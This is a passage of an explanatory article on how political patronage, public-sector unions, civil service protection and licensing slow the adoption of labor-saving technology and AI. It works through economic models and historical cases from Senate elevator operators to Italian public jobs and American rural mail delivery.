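# How patronage, unions, public employment and licensing affect the speed of AI adoption

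## What can keep a working machine out of use?

How quickly companies, governments and households start using AI regularly depends partly on what AI systems can do. It also depends on who decides whether to use them and what that person is free to decide. A mayor may owe an election to the city's employees, a port operator may have signed a contract on crew sizes, and a clinic may need a doctor's signature on work that software has already done. Politicians, unions and licensed professions also had a say over earlier machines, and much of the evidence on what to expect with AI comes from that history.

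A machine is technically capable of a job when it can do that job to an acceptable standard, even if only in a trial. It is in use when an organisation relies on it daily and has stopped doing the job the old way. Years can pass between the two. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) stress that even a clearly superior technology may spread slowly if institutions are rigid, infrastructure is missing or the people who would have to change have no incentive to.

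Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first practical use to general use. Economists often draw it as an S-shaped curve. A few technically minded or risk-tolerant users go first, most others follow once the technology's benefits are clear, and the cautious come last. In the usual formula the share of potential users at time t is K / (1 + e^−(a + st)), where K is the level at which use settles, s is the speed of the spread and a places the curve in time. Use grows fastest when it reaches half of K. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches fitted such curves to the spread of hybrid corn seed among farmers in the American Midwest.

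The adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's first practical use and its use in a given place or organisation. A barrier is a rule, contract or political interest that delays a technology people would otherwise adopt. A barrier may be worth having, for instance if it keeps a medical device away from patients until someone has checked that it is safe.

### How long technologies have taken

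The best-known estimate of adoption lags comes from Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2008), which covers 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. On average, countries adopted a technology 47 years after its invention, or 45 years in the 2010 journal version. The lags varied widely, with a median of 35 years and a standard deviation of 39 in the 2008 version. Half of the countries took about a century to adopt steam and motor ships, while half took fewer than 15 years to adopt personal computers.

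Most countries have no record of the year a technology arrived, so Comin and Hobijn inferred it from the curve of the technology's use over time, which climbs steeply at first and flattens later. Other things equal, if the climb is slowing more sharply in one country than in another at the same moment, the first country must have started more recently. Comin and Hobijn fitted the curve to American data, which they judged the most reliable, and then applied the American parameters to the other countries. For merchant steam and motor ships, this gives adoption dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788, so the American adoption lag is 25 years.

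The method fails fairly often. It produced a plausible and precise estimate for 836 of 1,278 country-technology pairs. For nearly a third of the pairs, the estimate put adoption more than ten years before the technology was invented, and Comin and Hobijn left those pairs out of the average.

In their theory of why lags exist, a producer pays a one-off cost to adopt a new production method. That cost falls, relative to what the method will earn, as the method slips behind the world's best, so the producer waits until the two are equal. Barriers add a markup, b, to the cost. In the long run the lag is proportional to ln(1 + b), so it is zero without a markup and twice as long when barriers quadruple the cost as when they double it. The size of the market affects how heavily a country uses a technology but not when the country adopts it.

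The term b covers anything that makes adoption more expensive, including a shortage of engineers as well as a union contract. It is much broader than a barrier as defined above, so the 47 years are not a measure of political delay. Differences between technologies account directly for 54% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries for 18%. A country's general institutions therefore explain only a modest part of the variation, although a group that resisted one particular machine in one country would not show up as a country effect. A separate paper, *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2009), tested whether lobbies slow technology and concluded that they do.

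Lags have since narrowed. In the 2008 data, a technology invented ten years later than another reached countries 4.3 years sooner after its invention, and this acceleration began long before computers. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the work to 25 technologies and found an average lag of 42 years, with poor countries catching up on rich ones. But the gap in how intensively countries used a technology after adopting it widened, and non-Western countries used technologies at about 47% of the Western level. Comin and Mestieri mention interest groups that capture the political system as one possible cause of light use, along with others such as a lack of roads for cars, but don't say which matters more.

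The most recent update, by Fink and colleagues, covers 31 technologies in 139 countries and finds an average adoption lag of 41 years. They report that the lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The two technologies in their sample from after 2000 had even shorter lags, of 7 years for third-generation mobile networks and 2 years for fourth-generation ones.

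There are three reasons to be cautious about applying the 2-year lag to AI. For mobile networks, Fink and colleagues counted everyone living within reach of a signal, whether or not they owned a phone that could use it. The lags also depend on the starting date. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a 1973 General Motors prototype, which gives a lag of 37 years, and a later starting date would give a shorter one. Most importantly, the lags are for whole countries. When some firms in a country have adopted a technology, many offices may still not have, and job protections would have their effect in those offices.

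### Four ways of protecting a job

Patronage means giving public jobs to political supporters in return for votes or party work. Americans called it the spoils system, and it had taken hold by the time Andrew Jackson won the presidency in 1828, according to DocsTeach's *Pendleton Act*, a teaching page on the law that curbed patronage.

Civil service protection means rules that fill public jobs by merit and limit dismissal. In the American federal government it dates to the Pendleton Act of 1883. According to the National Archives' *Milestone Documents*, the Act introduced competitive examinations and made it illegal to fire or demote covered employees for political reasons.

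In collective bargaining, an employer and a union negotiate pay and working rules. The resulting contract can also settle how the employer may bring in new equipment.

A person must have an occupational licence from a government agency to do certain work legally. A certification comes from a private body and shows only that the holder has a skill.

Patronage and civil service protection may both hold back a labor-saving machine, even though reformers brought in civil service protection to get rid of patronage. A politician who hands out jobs as rewards loses something when a machine removes one. Under strong civil service rules, the politician may be happy to see the job go but cannot easily dismiss the person in it. The savings then have to wait for attrition, as people resign or retire and are not replaced.

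### Bargaining with an elected employer

Union bargaining works differently with private companies than with governments. If a manufacturer agrees with its union to keep a machine out of the plant, its costs stay high, and it loses customers to a competitor that installs the machine and charges less. This eventually puts union members' jobs at risk, so both sides have a reason to settle for something the firm can afford.

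A city government has no competitor that could take over its permit office, and residents owe the taxes that fund the office whether or not it is efficient. Voters choose the people who run the city, and the employees and their families are among those voters. *The Road to Abood*, a Law & Liberty essay hostile to public-sector unions, argues that because government is a monopoly and spending tax money is a political decision, competition restrains neither what the union asks for nor what the employer concedes. The essay adds that even President Franklin D. Roosevelt, whose New Deal strengthened private-sector unions, rejected unionising government employees.

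The contrast between public and private employers seems broadly right, but it is easy to overstate. Taxpayers vote too, and they usually outnumber public employees. Legislatures set budgets that departments cannot exceed. Some private employers also face little competition, and a port with no other harbour nearby can pass on the cost of an expensive contract much as a city can. The argument does show that the check on a public employer is mostly political, and so depends on whether anyone is paying attention.

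### How many people the protections cover

American employers outside farming had 159.3 million jobs on their payrolls in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). About 23.3 million of these, or 14.6%, were government jobs. The average for the mostly rich member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development is higher, at 18.4% of all employment in 2023, according to the OECD's *Employment in general government*. Norway has the largest share at 30.1%, followed by Sweden and Denmark, while Chile, Japan and Korea are each below 10%. The American and OECD figures are calculated on slightly different bases. Part of the variation arises because some governments employ most doctors and teachers directly, while others pay private or non-profit organisations to employ them.

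The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026) puts union membership in 2025 at 32.9% of public-sector workers and 5.9% of private-sector workers. Because the private sector is much larger, the headcounts are almost equal, at 7.3 million and 7.4 million. Local government, which employs most police officers, firefighters and teachers, has the highest rate of any level of government, at 37.8%. Union contracts cover slightly more workers than belong to unions. CEPR's *Union Membership Stagnated in 2025* gives coverage of 36.4% in government and 6.8% in private business. Within the private sector, membership ranges from 17.8% in utilities and 13.6% in transportation and warehousing to 1.3% in professional and technical services and 0.8% in finance, so a typical American bank has no union contract that could restrict the use of a new system.

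Licensing covers more people than unions do. In 2025, 21.6% of employed Americans held a licence, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*. The share was 71.3% among healthcare practitioners and technicians, 59.8% in legal occupations and 48.3% in education, but only 8.9% in office and administrative support and 6.4% in computer and mathematical work. These shares don't measure how much work licensing protects, because the law does not necessarily close every part of a licensed job to machines.

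The groups overlap heavily, so adding the percentages would count many people two or three times. Half of all union members work for government. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by industry and class of worker* shows that 36.8% of government workers held a licence in 2024, against 18.9% of employees in private industry. About 8 million people were therefore both licensed and on a public payroll. A public school teacher may well have a government employer, a union contract and a licence, while a freelance translator probably has none of them.

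### Ordinary causes of delay

Most organisations that are slow to adopt a machine have reasons that involve no protected jobs. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* catalogues the ones that hold up AI in public offices, and most of them would be familiar to a private company:

- Cost. Agencies often do not know what a system will cost to run at full scale, and they struggle to show a return on the money. Contractors can cost three to four times as much per person as government employees.
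- Missing skills, the commonest complaint. In Britain 70% of government bodies called skills a barrier to AI adoption. In a 2024 union survey of 2,000 Australian public servants, 92% had received no training in using AI.
- Old computer systems and poor data. Some records exist only on paper, and others sit in formats that do not match.
- Procurement. An agency without technical staff cannot easily judge what a vendor is offering or whether the price is fair.
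- Distrust of the output. Officials are wary of risk, and many lack practical guidance on when they may rely on an AI system. The wariness has some basis, as by some estimates more than 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate of other projects.

Older technologies had similar problems. Fink and colleagues point out that the motor car needed roads, fuel stations and repair shops before it was much use to most people. Businesses also often had to reorganise before they benefited from a new technology.

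These causes can stall a project even when politics plays no part. In a Deloitte survey covering 14 countries, which the OECD cites, many commercial as well as government respondents had moved fewer than a third of their generative AI experiments into full production. So it is only weak evidence of a political barrier that 58% of nearly 1,500 AI projects in the European public sector were still in planning, pilot or development. Stronger evidence would be a comparison between two organisations with similar budgets, skills and equipment, only one of which had jobs to protect. Even that can mislead, because practical and political causes can be hard to separate. A ministry that has never trained its clerks to use a new system may lack the money, or its managers may prefer not to raise the subject with the clerks' union.

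## Why do politicians protect jobs that a machine could do?

Suppose a city of one million people employs 200 clerks to process permits, at a cost of $12 million a year, and software could do the same work for $2 million. The software would save each resident $10 a year, but each clerk would lose a $60,000 job. Few residents will go to a council meeting over $10, but the clerks will go, and they will remember at the next election how each councillor voted.

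So the mayor may gain very little from a purchase that would make the city richer. Theories of why politicians side with the clerks differ on what politicians stand to lose, and therefore on which machines politicians will delay.

### The few and the many

The economist Mancur Olson argued that every large group faces a problem of free riding. When a lobby, an organised group that presses politicians for favours, wins a tax break for an industry, every firm in the industry gets it, including firms that paid the lobby nothing. Each firm therefore does better if the others pay. In *Why Both the Right and the Left Have Failed*, a Resources article based on his 1982 book *The Rise and Decline of Nations*, Olson concluded that large groups organise only if they can reward people for joining or penalise them for staying out. A union, for example, may have a contract that obliges everyone in the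 plant to join. Econlib's biography of Olson gives the example of the Illinois Farm Bureau, which sold farmers cheap car insurance and lobbied for farm subsidies.

Clerks who share an office, and perhaps already a union, have much of this in place. Taxpayers mostly don't.

An organised group has reason to ask for favours that cost everyone else more than the group gains, because its members get the whole benefit and pay only a small part of the cost. If they make up 1% of the population, a rule that brings them $1 million leaves them better off as long as it costs the country less than $100 million. Olson compared such groups to wrestlers in a china shop, who break more than they carry off. Very broad organisations have less reason to behave this way. In Sweden, practically all unionised manual workers belonged to one organisation, so its members would have borne much of any damage it did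 to the economy.

Olson also thought the problem grows with time. Organising a group takes luck and good leadership, but a group that has formed seldom dissolves, so a country that avoids revolution and invasion accumulates groups. Olson used this to explain why Germany and Japan, where dictatorship and occupation had destroyed the old groups, grew faster after the Second World War than Britain did. Marginal Revolution's *The Rise and Decline and Rise Again of Mancur Olson* (2021) lists slower adoption of new technology among the implications Olson drew.

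The evidence for the theory as a whole is mixed. In *Explaining the Rain*, Heckelman (2007) reviewed more than 50 tests and judged that they generally supported Olson, though by no means all did. *Does Economic Sclerosis Set in With Age?*, by Oates and Wallis, examined American states across the twentieth century and found no convincing evidence that older states grew more slowly. Because economic growth has many causes, even a clear result would be weak evidence on whether organised groups keep machines out.

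Olson's preferred remedy was a wider market. Guilds in European towns lost power when customers could buy goods made in villages and suburbs where guild rules did not apply. A wider market does little to change a permit office, because it has no competitor.

### What an old producer will pay for a barrier

Olson's argument explains who will ask for protection but is less specific about when a politician will agree. In *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn treated a barrier to new technology as something that the producer of an old technology buys from a legislature.

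The model has three periods. In the first, only the producer of the old technology is in business, and it can offer legislators money in exchange for heavy regulation of the coming technology. The new technology arrives in the second period and is *d* times as productive as the old one. Both cost *a* per unit to make, but heavy regulation adds *τ* to the cost of the new one. By the third period, its makers have learned to produce it more cheaply.

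Buyers will choose the new technology in the second period, in spite of the regulation, if

d × (a / (a + τ))^α ≥ 1

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much output rises as a buyer adds equipment. Let a = 1, τ = 1 and α = 0.5, so regulation doubles the cost of the new technology. The term (1/2)^0.5 is about 0.71. If the new technology is 1.2 times as good as the old one, the left side is 0.85 and buyers stay with the old one. If it is more than about 1.41 times as good, they switch immediately, and any money the old producer spent on a barrier would be wasted.

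Without regulation, the old producer in this example would sell nothing in the second period, so it will pay up to the whole profit that regulation preserves. That profit shrinks as the new technology improves, because the old producer has to cut its price to keep customers. In this model, the old producer will therefore pay more to block a small improvement than a large one. Comin and Hobijn's formulas give a profit of 0.060 units of output when the new technology is 1.1 times as good, 0.050 when it is 1.2 times as good and 0.005 when it is 1.4 times as good.

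Legislators accept the offer if it covers what they risk:

payment ≥ 2b(1 − β) + S

The value of one period in office is b, and β falls below 1 if passing the regulation endangers re-election. S is the cost of getting around courts and other authorities. Voters who can remove a legislator and judges who punish bribery raise the price of the regulation. A long delay in adoption is therefore possible only if the new technology is just modestly better and the legislature is cheap to persuade.

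The delay is also temporary. With the numbers above and a technology 1.2 times as good, buyers switch once its production cost falls from 1 to below 0.44, even if the regulation stays in place. Comin and Hobijn designed the model this way because, in their reading of history, political barriers have not kept a new technology out forever. They also considered whether the new producer could pay the old one to stop opposing it. Both could be better off, but such a contract would be hard to enforce.

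Comin and Hobijn's model is about firms and bribes. Applying it to the permit office means replacing the old producer with the clerks, and the bribes with votes or campaign work. This seems reasonable, but Comin and Hobijn did not test it.

### Two centuries of technologies

Nobody has good records of how much lobbying each technology met, so Comin and Hobijn looked for indirect evidence of its effect. If lobbies matter, a country's political institutions should affect the spread of technologies with a close predecessor more than the spread of technologies far ahead of anything before them.

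Comin and Hobijn used historical estimates to sort 20 technologies by how much better each one was than its predecessor. The telegraph cut the time to send a page from Chicago to New York from ten days to five minutes, so couriers had no chance of stopping it. The telephone was only about three times as fast as the telegraph over a few typical tasks. As late as 1893, the fastest steamships were about 20% faster than the best sailing ships. They then compared how these technologies spread in 23 industrial countries between 1788 and 2001, and asked whether democracy, military rule, the effectiveness of the courts, and how freely the legislature could act made more difference to the technologies with a close predecessor.

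Comin and Hobijn found that democracy and effective courts helped technologies with a close predecessor spread more than they helped other technologies, while military rule held back those with a close predecessor more. Powerful legislatures also slowed them. A strong legislature gives lobbies a reason to pay its members, even though people usually count it as a sign of good government. Comin and Hobijn estimate that these effects account for about half of the variation in the spread of technologies with close predecessors.

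In the late nineteenth century, China had rivers and canals that could carry freight, and boat owners and officials who profited from shipping the state's rice by water opposed the railways. Officials refused permits or made builders use Chinese materials, and opponents blew up bridges. By the end of the century, China had 829 kilometres of track. Spain, with about a nineteenth of the area, had 13 times as much track. Its government had been nearly as autocratic as China's for part of the period, but the country had no navigable rivers and therefore no canal interests to oppose railways.

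The other case is Japan in the 1930s, under military rule. Owners of older cotton mills persuaded the government to bring their industry under a law that limited output. Mills had to leave some of their spindles idle, and from late 1935 they had to idle a larger share of recently installed spindles than of old ones.

These stories are suggestive, but China and Spain differed in many ways besides their rivers, and China is not among the 23 countries in the statistical test. The test has weaknesses too. The figure of one half rests on the assumption that lobbying is the only reason why institutions matter more for some technologies than for others. The result for courts loses statistical significance in several of the checks. When Comin and Hobijn relied only on changes within each country over time, the result for legislatures remained significant, but the effects of democracy and military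 rule fell by about half and, in their main classification, lost significance.

The largest gap in Comin and Hobijn's evidence on jobs is in the technologies they studied. They describe only one of the 20, the industrial robot, as labor-saving. They tested whether companies with an old product delay a new one, and left the effect of unions to other research.

### Why not share the gains?

A serious objection is that if the software saves the city $10 million a year, the city could pay each of the 200 clerks $40,000 a year to stay at home and still be $2 million better off. The economists Gary Becker and Donald Wittman argued that democracies tend towards efficient policies because the people who gain from a better policy can compensate those who lose. According to Econlib, Olson called this utopian. When an inefficient policy costs millions of people a little each, they find it very hard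 to organize to change it.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) concluded in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* that the groups that block major economic change are those that expect to lose political power as well as income. They found few cases in which people who stood to lose only income had stopped such a change. The Luddites, skilled English textile workers who lost their livelihoods to machines, failed. A group powerful enough to block a technology should also be able to let it in and tax the proceeds, which would often pay better.

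In their model a monopolist controls the government and must decide whether to block a rival with a better technology. With slightly simplified letters, it blocks if

(q − s)R + M − sG > C

The monopolist keeps power with probability q if it blocks the rival and s if it doesn't. R is the value of holding office, M is the monopolist's current profit, G is the most it could collect by taxing the rival, and C is the cost of blocking.

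Let R = 10, M = 2, G = 3 and C = 1. If the monopolist's power is completely secure, q and s are both 1 and the left side is −1, so the monopolist lets the technology in and taxes it. If q is 0.9 and s is 0.6, the left side rises to 3.2 and the monopolist blocks the technology. Its profit and the rival's technology are the same in both cases, so the different decision comes from the threat to its power.

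Acemoglu and Robinson used this to explain why railways reached some countries so late. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 kilometres of track and Germany 5,856, while the Russian empire had 501 and the Habsburg empire 1,357. Industrialisation threatened landowners' incomes in all four. British landowners could count on the House of Lords to protect them, and German landowners allied with the industrialists, so neither group tried to stop the railways. The Russian and Habsburg rulers did try, because they expected industry to bring political upheaval. Russia changed course only after defeat in the Crimean War showed how vulnerable its backwardness had made it.

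They describe their explanation for the difference between the countries as speculative. Acemoglu and Robinson (2002) later refined the theory in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*. In their version, ruling groups rarely block change when political competition is strong, or when they are so entrenched that nothing threatens them. They block it when competition is limited but their hold on power is still in danger.

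The distinction between losing income and losing power is useful, but a clerks' union can lose both. It cannot tax the savings from the software, so it can only ask the city for compensation, which a later council may stop paying. By then the clerks will have left, and the union will have lost most of the members and votes that gave it influence. The clerks therefore have good reason to doubt the promise of $40,000 a year and to hold on to their jobs.

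### Why a job ties a voter better than cash

The same lack of trust affects politicians who want to reward supporters. Robinson and Thierry Verdier studied this problem in *The Political Economy of Clientelism* (clientelism is the exchange of personal benefits for political support). They asked why governments do so much of their redistribution through wasteful public jobs when they could hand out money.

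A candidate who pays for votes before the election cannot be sure of getting them. A candidate who promises to pay afterwards may not do it, and no court will enforce the deal. Robinson and Verdier argue that offering a job solves both problems under two conditions. First, the job must pay better than what the worker could get elsewhere, which is common where supervisors cannot easily observe effort, because an employer then has to make the job worth keeping. Second, the politician must want to employ the worker even after the election, so that the promise is believable.

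A politician can give a patronage job to one person and withhold it from a neighbour, which is hard to do with a new road, and the next administration can take the job away. The worker's future income therefore depends on the politician winning the next election. In *The Political Economy of Clientelism*, Robinson and Verdier count a poorer supply of public goods among the harms of this form of redistribution. They expect it to be most attractive where inequality is high and productivity is low.

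A labor-saving machine undermines the second condition of this arrangement. Once software can process the permits, the mayor has no practical reason to keep a supporter at the desk, and the offer of a job at the next election becomes less believable. A politician who relies on such offers would lose a means of winning votes, similar to the loss of power feared by the ruling groups that Acemoglu and Robinson describe. Strong civil service protection changes this, because the clerk's income no longer depends on who is in office. Clerks with secure jobs may still defend them, but as an organised group, as in Olson's theory.

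### An agency director and a political overseer

All these theories predate the current wave of AI. *AI adoption in bureaucracies* (Pieroni and Rossello Roig, 2026) combines several of their elements in a model of a government agency, where two people with different interests decide how much AI the agency uses. The director runs the agency day to day, within limits set by a political overseer, who is an elected official or minister.

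The director tries to maximise

B(N_L + N_H + θA) + αQ − C − P(A)

where N_L is the number of routine workers, N_H the number of experts and A the amount of AI.

- B is the value to the director of running a large organisation, with the budget and influence that come with it. If θ is zero, budget authorities count only people, and a director who replaces clerks with software ends up with a smaller empire. If θ is positive, AI systems also help to justify a budget.
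- αQ is the weight the director puts on the agency's output.
- C is the cost of staff and technology.
- P(A) is the political cost of AI to the director, through hostile press coverage or questions from legislators. It rises faster as the agency uses more AI.

The overseer tries to maximise

βQ − γC − R(A) − L(ΔN)

The first two terms are the electoral reward for better services and the penalty for spending taxpayers' money. R(A) stands for organised opposition from unions, professional associations and civil liberties groups. L(ΔN) is the penalty for visible increases or cuts in staff numbers, since voters may see an increase as waste and a cut as a decline in service.

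The overseer first sets a budget, a ceiling on AI and a minimum number of staff of each kind, which Pieroni and Rossello Roig call an employment floor. The director then chooses staff and AI within those limits. The overseer allows some AI only if the benefit of a small initial amount, in better service and any savings, outweighs the opposition it would provoke. Pieroni and Rossello Roig expect delays before elections, when visible staff changes are most politically damaging, and where interest groups are well organised.

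Suppose an agency has 1,000 forms to process each day. A clerk handles 10 and one unit of AI handles 100, so the agency starts with 100 clerks. If the floor is 80 clerks, the director can buy two units of AI and cut 20 posts. A third unit would add nothing to routine work, because all the forms are already processed and the agency can't cut any more clerks. Further AI is worth buying only if it makes the experts more productive. In the model it does, and the agency hires more experts as a result.

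The prediction of more expert jobs depends on Pieroni and Rossello Roig's assumption that AI can replace routine workers one for one but can only assist experts. If AI could do an expert's whole task, the prediction might well fail.

They also give arguments for and against staffing floors. Protected staff can catch an AI system's mistakes while it is unreliable, and secure employees have less reason to oppose it. But a floor can tie people to work that no longer needs them. They propose a compromise in which the floor falls with each successful introduction of AI.

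### What the federal data measure

Pieroni and Rossello Roig compared their model with staffing records for American federal agencies over 23 quarters, from early 2019 to late 2024. Their exposure index measures how far AI could do or help with the tasks in a job, whether or not anyone uses it. An agency's exposure is the average score of its occupations, weighted by how many people work in each.

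When an agency's exposure rose by one standard deviation more in a quarter, its share of routine jobs (administrative, clerical and blue-collar) was 1.42 percentage points lower, after allowing for changes in pay, headcount and staff make-up. Its share of expert jobs was 1.50 points higher. Both changes are in the direction the model predicts.

Pieroni and Rossello Roig say themselves that these findings are not evidence that AI caused the change. Each occupation's exposure score stayed fixed throughout, so an agency's exposure could change only if its mix of staff changed. An agency that hired analysts and lost warehouse workers would have recorded rising exposure and a falling share of routine jobs even if it used no AI. The comparison also has no measure of floors, elections or union opposition, so it cannot show whether politics slowed anything. ChatGPT, which brought generative AI to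 most offices' attention, came out in late November 2022, more than halfway through the period.

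## Has political patronage kept machines out of government?

If politicians protect jobs because jobs win elections, the effect should be clearest where they openly handed out jobs as rewards. The American federal government had tens of thousands of such jobs in the 1890s, and Congress still had a few in the 2010s. Patronage rarely kept out a new way of working entirely. More often, patronage workers stayed on beside the machine or lost their jobs to a service that voters preferred.

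### Elevator operators in the Capitol

The US Capitol got its first elevator in 1873, sixteen years after the first passenger elevator, according to the Architect of the Capitol (2017), the office that maintains the building. It cost $8,259.21 and was so noisy that a hydraulic elevator had replaced it by 1876. Legislators had a personal reason to want the first one, since it was mainly for senators, members and officers of the two houses, according to an 1873 newspaper report cited by The Hill is Home (2023), a neighbourhood news site.

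The elevators needed operators, and senators gave those jobs to supporters. *Upward Mobility* (2013), a Washington Examiner article critical of the practice, describes how Warren Featherstone Reid got one of them in 1949. He was studying at George Washington University and got the job through a hometown friend with political connections. Reid remembered it as one of the best jobs available, with a set shift and no overtime.

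The elevators became automatic in the 1960s and 1970s, but the Senate kept operators on the ones reserved for senators. A 1991 law (reprinted by CustomsMobile) moved the Senate's operators from the Architect of the Capitol to the Senate's sergeant at arms. Over the five years before the 2013 article, the Senate paid its operators more than $1.2 million, or about $240,000 a year. The longest-serving operator earned more than $41,000 in the year to March 2012.

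The sergeant at arms' office told the Washington Examiner that the operators had nine duties besides running the elevators. Most involved clearing a path for senators, and others included directing lost tourists and staffing the galleries during recesses. Crowding seems to have been a nuisance, since Senator Frank Lautenberg complained in 2006 of having to shove through people to board. The article counters that the sergeant at arms listed the operators as nonessential when a government shutdown threatened in 2011. This is weaker evidence against the jobs than it sounds, because a shutdown also sends home many people whose work the government needs over a full year.

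The Senate's elevator operators are the clearest example of a patronage job outliving its task, but the example is very small. They cost each American less than a tenth of a cent a year, so hardly anyone had a reason to campaign against them. The Senate also installed the automatic elevators, but it kept the operators and so went without the savings in labor.

Patronage may not be the whole explanation. Most office buildings switched to automatic elevators in the 1950s and 1960s, but Washingtonian describes a private one in downtown Washington, the Ring Building, that kept its operators because the owner and tenants liked them. Politicians had no say in that decision. In the House of Representatives' office buildings, most elevators were still manually operated in 1988, according to a staff magazine from the Architect of the Capitol. Patronage could have contributed to that delay, but so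 could the cost of replacing old equipment in a large group of buildings.

### Jobs as a way to share income

A government may keep paying for unnecessary work because the job exists to give someone an income. Alesina, Baqir and Easterly (2000), in *Redistributive public employment*, argued that politicians use public jobs as "disguised" redistribution when voters would reject an open transfer from rich to poor. They found significantly more public employment in American cities where income inequality and ethnic fragmentation were higher.

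Italy is the best-measured case. *Redistribution Through Public Employment* (Alesina, Danninger and Rostagno, 1999) describes a government that wants to send money from the richer North to the poorer South. Northern voters might block a direct subsidy. If the government instead hires forest rangers and places most of them in the South, those voters cannot easily tell how many the forests need.

In 1995 the public sector employed about 12% of workers in the North and more than 20% in the South. Alesina and colleagues estimated how much of the South's public wage bill was really a subsidy with the formula

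subsidy share = Q + (1 − Q)P

Here Q is the share of southern public jobs beyond what the North's employment pattern would predict, and P is the share of southern public pay above a northern benchmark. Italy paid almost the same public wages everywhere, although living costs were about 14% lower in the South. If Q is 0.40 and P is 0.15, the subsidy share of the wage bill is 0.49. The preferred range was 43% to 52%, or about half.

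The output figures support the same conclusion. About 25,000 tax inspectors in the North collected 213 trillion lire in 1996, while a similar number in the South collected 34 trillion. A northern postal worker handled ten times as much mail as a southern one. These gaps exaggerate the difference in effort, since a poorer region has less income to tax and probably sends fewer letters. The estimate of one half also assumes that the North was correctly staffed, which may not be true.

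The savings from a labor-saving tool may be much smaller to a politician than they first appear. Suppose a southern clerk earns $30,000, half of it a disguised subsidy, and software could do the clerk's work for $5,000. On paper, replacing the clerk saves $25,000. But if the government still wants the clerk to have $15,000, it saves only $10,000, and it must pay the $15,000 as an open transfer, which northern taxpayers may refuse to fund.

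The government could also buy the software and keep the clerk, as the Senate did with its elevators. Service might improve, and nobody would lose their income. But a clerk with nothing left to do makes the subsidy easy to see, so a politician who wants to keep it hidden may prefer not to buy the software. Alesina and colleagues did not study technology, so this is an inference from their argument. The same argument suggests that resistance should be weaker where dismissed workers can find other work or get support. In the mid-1990s, unemployment was 21% in southern Italy against 6.7% in the North, and the Italian welfare state did little for people who were temporarily out of work.

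### What patronage does to the work itself

Economists have better evidence on whether patronage makes government perform worse, but those studies measure staff quality and office output, not whether offices adopted machines.

*Strengthening State Capacity* (Aneja and Xu, 2023) studies the gradual spread of the Pendleton Act through American post offices. The Act's protections reached 23 cities with more than 50 postal workers each in 1883, then smaller cities from 1893, and eventually nearly 600 cities in total. The paper compares the change in delivery errors in reformed cities with the change elsewhere, using data from 2,319 cities between 1875 and 1905. Errors fell by 15% to 20% more in the reformed cities, and each carrier handled more mail.

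The reformed offices did not hire more people or noticeably different people. The gains were largest in election years, when unprotected offices lost many of their clerks and carriers. Xu says in the American Economic Association's *Building better bureaucracy* (2024) that the researchers first expected merit-based hiring to explain the improvement, but the gains came mainly from lower turnover.

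Moreira and Pérez (2024), in *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance*, studied the same Act in the largest customs districts. Turnover fell there too, and the employees who had to sit the exams came from better professional backgrounds, but revenue collection did not become significantly more cost-effective. Districts responded to the Act by hiring more people into posts that were exempt from the exams, and the Act did not change how top managers were chosen.

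Patronage also survives alongside modern hiring rules. Brazil fills about 70% of its public jobs through competitive exams. *Patronage and Selection in Public Sector Organizations* (Colonnelli, Prem and Teso, 2020) links employment records for 1997 to 2014 to about two million candidates and campaign donors in local elections. It compares supporters of the winning and losing parties in mayoral races decided by five points or less, where chance could easily have decided the result. Of the losers' supporters, 22.5% had a public job. Backing the winner raised that share by 10.5 percentage points, or 47%.

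Most of the effect came from jobs that required no exam. Supporters who had recently switched parties did about as well as loyal ones, so shared beliefs are an unlikely explanation. Supporters lost their jobs as soon as their party lost power. The least competent supporters, judged by their qualifications for the job and their earlier private-sector pay, benefited most.

The pattern is similar in senior posts. *The Costs of Patronage* (Xu, 2018) studies the governors of British colonies between 1854 and 1966. According to Microeconomic Insights' *The costs of public sector patronage*, governors with family, school or university ties to the minister in London earned 10% more because they got better-paid colonies. Governors served fixed six-year terms, so Xu could compare the same governor in the same colony under ministers with and without such a tie. Governors raised 4% less revenue a year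 while they were connected to the minister, mostly because they gave settlers more tax exemptions. Both gaps disappeared after a 1930 reform took away the minister's free choice of governors.

Xu's study is the most relevant to machines, because colonies with connected governors also invested less in public goods such as infrastructure. An office with weak staff and constant turnover would probably struggle to introduce new equipment. But high turnover could also make a machine easier to introduce, since a new administration can leave posts empty after an election without dismissing anyone with a secure claim to the job. The studies cannot show which effect is larger.

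### Why Congress gave up its postmasters

The Post Office had far more patronage jobs than the Capitol. In the early 1890s, about 77,000 fourth-class postmasters, the lowest-paid grade, were political appointees. The typical one kept a general store and earned most of his money selling goods to people who came in for their mail, according to *Rural Free Delivery* (Wells, 2025). The district's representative in Congress chose the postmasters, who in return placed the representative's literature in newspapers and passed on local complaints. Each representative had some 200 to 250 of these posts to fill, according to the history website Bunk.

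City residents had received mail at home since 1863, but a farmer five miles from the post office needed about three and a half hours to walk there and back. John Wanamaker, postmaster general under President Benjamin Harrison, thought it made more sense for one carrier to visit 50 households than for 50 households to travel to town. Rural free delivery was a new way of organizing work that at first used nothing more advanced than a horse and wagon, but it replaced postmasters much as a labor-saving machine would have. In an 1899 trial in Carroll County, Maryland, the department closed 63 of 94 post offices and ended 33 private mail contracts, replacing them with 26 carriers and four postal wagons. Postal revenue in the county rose 23%, and the net cost of the year's trial was $236.

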